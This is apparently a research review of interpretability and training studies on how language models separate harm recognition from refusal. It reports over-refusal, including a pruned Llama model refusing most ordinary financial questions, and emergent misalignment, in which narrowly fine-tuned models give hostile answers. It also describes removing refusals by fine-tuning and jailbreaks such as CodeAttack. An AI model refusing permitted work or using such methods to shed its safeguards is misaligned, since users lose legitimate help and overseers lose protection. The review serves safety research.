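Reblitz-Richardson concludes that models learn moral content in pretraining and that post-training builds refusal largely from scratch. The paper contrasts 0.155 for refusal with 0.999 for moral content, but the second figure compares versions of the model within pretraining. From base model to chat model, the figure for moral content is 0.757, so the gap is smaller but still large. Part of the gap may come from learning the chat format, because the final refusal direction is taken from a template token that plays little role before post-training.

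The moral subspace also differs from the harm direction. Weng and colleagues found better evidence that harm recognition predates refusal training, since probes could already detect harm in the base models they tested.

### Fine-tuning a model to comply

If post-training mostly adds refusal, further training might remove the refusal and leave the harm signal intact. Zhao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant replies. The models then began to answer harmful requests that were not in the training data, but the average harm score for those requests at the last instruction token barely changed, regardless of the number of training examples.

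To examine refusal after fine-tuning, the group also computed a new direction at the last prompt token, from harmless requests that the model accepted to harmful ones that it now accepted too. Adding this direction to harmless requests still made the model refuse at high rates, even though the model had accepted both sets of requests used to compute it. The effect weakened only slightly with more training examples.

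The last prompt token therefore still distinguished harmful from harmless requests in a way that could affect refusal. One explanation is that fine-tuning raised the threshold for refusing. Suppose harmful requests score 6 along the refusal direction, harmless ones score 0, and the threshold rises from 4 to 7. The model now answers both, but the difference between them is still 6. Adding that difference to a harmless request at a single token would raise its score only to 6, the same as a harmful request that the model now answers. The group's usual method adds the vector to every token of the instruction, which could raise the score above 7.

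The experiment has several limits:

- The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the group describes the fine-tuning as narrow.
- The models themselves had produced the compliant replies, so learning them required little change beyond no longer refusing.
- The reported harm score is an average over harmful requests. It doesn't show whether the scores of harmless requests rose too, or whether the score fell for some kinds of harm.
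- The test requests were new, but the group didn't leave out a harm category.

The result is therefore good evidence that a model can stop refusing without losing its harm signal, but weak evidence about whether the change extends to unseen kinds of harm.

### Pruning one harm category and testing another

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, did separate their training and test categories. They pruned Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, which means they set selected weights to zero.

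To choose the weights, the group measured how much each one helped the model produce harmful replies. Let $L$ be the negative log-probability of a harmful reply, so that a higher $L$ means the model is less likely to write it. Setting a weight $w$ to zero changes $L$ by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx -\,w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The group pruned the weights with the largest positive values, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The pruned models wrote far fewer usable harmful replies, even when the researchers prevented them from refusing. Pruning random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

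The researchers tested transfer across five categories: malware, physical harm, privacy violation, adult content and hate speech. To prune on malware and test on privacy, for example, they used only malware requests that didn't also involve privacy for pruning, and removed requests involving malware from the privacy test set. A language model labelled the pruning requests, and the researchers checked by hand that none belonged to the test category. They ran a comparison only if at least 50 requests remained for pruning.

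Pruning the weights selected for one category of harm substantially reduced harmful replies in another, for almost every pair of categories. The researchers had disabled refusal in this test, so the reduction didn't come from the models refusing more often. The weights selected for different harms also overlapped considerably, but had almost no overlap with the weights for answering trivia questions.

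This shows that models use some of the same weights to write different kinds of harmful replies. It is weaker evidence about what new training would do, because the models' developers had probably already trained them to refuse all five kinds of harm, and that training may be why the weights are shared. A model that had never learned to refuse privacy violations might not use the same weights for those replies as for other harmful ones.

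The models' training history does seem to matter. Orgad and colleagues pruned successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, again with refusal disabled. They recorded the largest reduction in harmful output that cost at most 10 percentage points of accuracy on trivia:

| Version of OLMo-3-7B | Reduction in harmful output |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 38.5% |
| After preference optimisation | 94.1% |
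| After reinforcement learning | 95.6% |

The large change came during preference optimisation, which did not move the moral subspace in Reblitz-Richardson's measurements. Training can therefore reorganise how a model produces harmful replies without much changing how it represents moral content. Orgad and colleagues caution that they can't attribute the change to preference optimisation itself, because no controlled comparison isolates that stage.

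### Separate measures of harm recognition and refusal

Orgad and colleagues also tested what else changed when they pruned the weights behind harmful replies. They measured whether the models refused harmful requests, whether they could say if a request was harmful, and how well they could explain why. Pruned models often refused even to discuss harmful requests, so for every measure except refusal, the researchers supplied the opening of the answer:

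| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After | Qwen2.5-14B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of replies (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests refused | 85% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

The researchers conclude that producing harmful content is separate from understanding it. The table mostly supports this, because harmful replies nearly disappeared while the models could still identify and explain most harmful requests. But Llama's false-alarm rate rose from 2% to 32%, so pruning did affect its judgments of harm.

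The change also spread to harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Llama refused 70.1% of ordinary questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model refused only 1.4% of them after pruning, but it apologised before answering 73% of the time. Financial advice was not one of the five test categories, so unwanted caution, like the intended effect, can spread to new subjects.

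In a separate experiment on Qwen, the group pruned the weights that helped the model recognise harmful requests. The pruned model then classified none of the harmful requests as harmful, yet it still refused 81% of them. However, it answered "no" to almost every question, so it may have lost the ability to answer "yes" rather than the ability to recognise harm. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model refused without recognising the harm. Its average score on a group of reasoning tests, which includes a set of yes-or-no questions, also fell from 0.66 to 0.51. In Llama, the researchers couldn't damage harm recognition this way without also damaging the model's general abilities.

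Pruning against refusal also affected harm judgments. Afterward, Llama called 39% of harmless requests harmful, and Qwen called only 63% of harmful requests harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that the harm score stayed stable after fine-tuning. The two results may be compatible, because the harm score is based on activations while the pruning study measured stated judgments, and a model's answer can change even if its activations at the end of the request do not. Measuring both activations and stated judgments in the same modified model would show whether pruning and fine-tuning really differ in their effects.

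### Why narrow training might spread

Training a model to accept unsafe content in one area can make it unsafe in others. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning may often act on refusal, which different harm categories share, rather than on harm representations, which are more specific to each category. They leave this explanation for future work.

A hypothetical example using the reported cosines illustrates the prediction. Suppose harmful requests in every category score 6, and the model refuses any request that scores above 4. Training on fraud then shifts the activations for all requests back along the fraud direction, which lowers the fraud score by 3. If this is fraud's refusal direction, which has a cosine of 0.89 with other categories' refusal directions, scores in those categories fall by about 2.7, to 3.3, and the model would answer those requests too. If it is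 a harm direction with a cosine of 0.6, scores in other categories fall by 1.8, to 4.2, and the model would still refuse those requests.

A slightly stronger push would make the model answer in both cases. The spread of unsafe behaviour alone is therefore weak evidence for the conjecture, because a change to the harm signal could also spread. How far the behaviour spreads, and to which categories, would be more informative. Refusal may also be less shared than the conjecture assumes, since Park and colleagues found that category residuals can cause refusals and that these effects vary between models.

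The pruning study includes an indirect test involving emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Before fine-tuning on one subject, they pruned weights associated with bad answers on another. The pruned models usually gave fewer misaligned answers outside the training subject, but they still learned to give bad advice within it.

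The effects of narrow training seem to spread partly through weights that several subjects share. These don't appear to be mainly the weights behind harmful replies, because pruning the weights behind harmful replies reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally and by a smaller amount. A shared refusal signal can't easily explain the bad answers either, because the test questions were ordinary open-ended ones that a model would have no reason to refuse.

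The conjecture more plausibly explains why refusals disappear across harm categories. One could test it by training a model to comply in one category and then measuring refusals, harm scores and refusal scores in the others. If the conjecture is right, harm scores should stay stable, and refusals should fall most in the categories whose refusal directions are closest to the trained category's. None of the studies discussed here makes this comparison.

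### Training harm and refusal together

If models fail because they register harm without refusing, one remedy is to train the two signals to occur together. Chua and colleagues built a fine-tuning method for this and named it HARC, for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the activation at the last instruction token and the harm direction, and let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the matching cosine for refusal, at a template token after the instruction. On a harmful prompt, HARC minimises

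$$\max(0,\; m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $m$ is a target level. The penalty is zero once both cosines reach $m$. On a harmless prompt, the method penalises either cosine for rising above zero. It applies the same penalties to activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of the reply, because the model sometimes registers harm only while it is writing.

The training loss has two more terms. One trains the model to write refusals to harmful prompts, and the other keeps its replies to harmless prompts close to the original model's. The researchers recompute the directions every 200 steps as the weights change, and blend the new ones with the old.

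The main comparison is with ordinary fine-tuning on the same harmful and harmless prompts, in which the model simply learns to reproduce the replies. Attack success in this table is the average over four kinds of jailbreak, and over-refusal is the share of acceptable requests that the model refused:

| Model and training | Attack success | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|
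| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made both models safer against attacks but more than doubled their over-refusal. HARC blocked more attacks, mostly lowered over-refusal, and kept average scores on tests of general ability close to the original model's. It also worked on Llama-3.1-70B, where three of the four attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time.

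Besides linking the two directions, HARC includes a term that preserves replies to harmless prompts, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks. This term could account for much of the difference in over-refusal, so using the same data doesn't quite isolate the effect of linking the directions, contrary to what Chua and colleagues argue.

The formula also doesn't make refusal depend on harm, because its penalty uses separate terms to raise the two scores on the same training prompts. The researchers did find that the harm and refusal directions became more aligned in the layers they trained, so some link may have formed. But in Llama these were layers 25 to 28, and Reblitz-Richardson's swaps suggested that Llama-3.1's refusals are mostly determined before layer 16. The gains may therefore come partly from the term that trains refusals directly.

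HARC's main results don't include a test on an unseen harm category. Chua and colleagues checked that the test prompts did not appear in the training data, but new prompts can still involve familiar kinds of harm. The test does show transfer to new styles of attack, though this depended on the original models' harm signal. The method worked least well on CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task, because those prompts produced almost no harm signal in the original models. The researchers say that HARC strengthens an existing recognition signal and can't create one.

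The same limit should apply to new kinds of harm. HARC might help with a privacy violation that the model recognises but seldom refuses, though it would do little for one the model doesn't recognise. Fine-tuning on roughly 160 harmful examples was also enough to undo the change.

### Refusals and harm judgments as training targets

Fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse new harms in two ways, which have different effects on harmless requests. In the earlier privacy example, the refusal threshold is 4, and harmful privacy requests score 2 on the general harm direction and 5 on a second direction. Suppose a harmless question with an alarming word scores 3 on the general direction and 0 on the second:

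| Change to the model | Harmful privacy request | Harmless question with an alarming word |
|---|---|---|
| None | Score 2, threshold 4: answers | Score 3, threshold 4: answers |
| Lower threshold | Score 2, threshold 1.5: refuses | Score 3, threshold 1.5: refuses |
| Refusal also uses the second direction | Score 7, threshold 4: refuses | Score 3, threshold 4: answers |

Both changes appear to transfer to privacy, but only the results on harmless requests show that a lower refusal threshold caused one of the improvements. Any test on an unseen category therefore also needs to report over-refusal.

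Training on refusals could produce either change. The higher over-refusal after ordinary fine-tuning in the HARC experiment looks more like the result of a lower refusal threshold. Training on harm judgments might instead lead a model to use more of the information it has about a request, but there is little direct evidence for this.

Some methods combine the two targets. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) fine-tunes base models on replies that explain why a request is harmful and redirect the user, instead of on standard refusals. A chat model instructed to analyse the harm writes these replies. Their wording varies more than that of stock refusals, so the trained model is less likely to learn only a single opening phrase. But they still decline the request, so harm and refusal occur together in the training data.

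*Think Before Refusal* (2025) aims to reduce refusals of harmless requests by training models to reflect on safety before they respond. Its safety data cover seven kinds of harm, including privacy violations, fake news and self-harm. One could test whether reflection helps on unseen harms by leaving out each kind in turn and comparing models trained with and without reflection.

Some evidence also favours plain refusals. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) studies which safety examples best keep a model safe while it learns another task, and reports that refusals are particularly effective. The researchers suggest that refusals give a clear signal that helps models recognise harmful intent, but they do not settle why refusals work. The examples could also keep a model safe by holding its refusal threshold low, without changing how it recognises harm.

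Explaining harm and refusing harmful requests may not be fully separate inside the model. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights that helped Qwen2.5-14B explain why requests are harmful, the harmfulness of its replies rose from 0.17 to 0.51 once the researchers had bypassed refusal. They suggest that these weights also contribute to refusal. If so, training a model to explain harm might also strengthen its refusals.

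A limited search found no study that fine-tunes a model for safety with one harm category left out and then tests it on that category. It also found no study that directly compares training on refusals with training on harm judgments by testing both on unseen harms. The pruning study is the closest, but it removes existing weights instead of training the model on new examples.

### Safety labels from a smaller model

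Developers may not have reliable labels for every training example, so researchers have studied whether a smaller model's labels are good enough to train a larger one. This is called weak-to-strong generalisation. A common measure is the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovers:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

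If the weak model is 70% accurate, and the strong model reaches 80% when trained on the weak model's labels and 90% when trained on correct labels, then the recovered share is $(80 - 70)/(90 - 70) = 0.5$.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization beyond Accuracy* (2024) used labels from the smallest GPT-2 model to train the next size up on a safety task. The larger model did better than the one that supplied its labels but worse than a model trained on correct labels. The researchers also combined the votes of several weak models to get better labels. Voting can cancel unrelated mistakes, but it won't correct shared ones, such as when all the weak models overlook the same kind of harm.

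*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to recognise the more harmless of two replies. It divided the examples at random into three sets of 4,000, one to train the initial models, one for the weak model to label and one to test the results. A random split should put similar kinds of harm in all three sets, so the results don't show how the models would do on an unseen category.

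*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) used a similar task but also tested conflicting goals. In one condition, the strong model learned only from the weak model's harmlessness labels. In another, it also learned from helpfulness labels. The second condition resembles ordinary chat training, in which the same model has to answer most requests and refuse some.

These experiments can't separate harm recognition from refusal. They use GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters, which are base models without a chat model's refusal training. In the two studies that compare replies, the labels also describe how harmless a reply is, whereas refusal depends on how harmful the request is. A limited search found no weak-to-strong study that uses a smaller chat model's refusals as labels, and none that leaves a harm category out of training.

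Such a study could fine-tune copies of one larger model on a smaller model's harm judgments, on its refusals, or on correct labels, and leave the same category out of all three training sets. Comparing the copies on that category would then show how much of the drop in performance comes from weak labels. If the training set with correct labels included the category, the comparison would mix up the effect of weak labels with the effect of never having seen that kind of harm.
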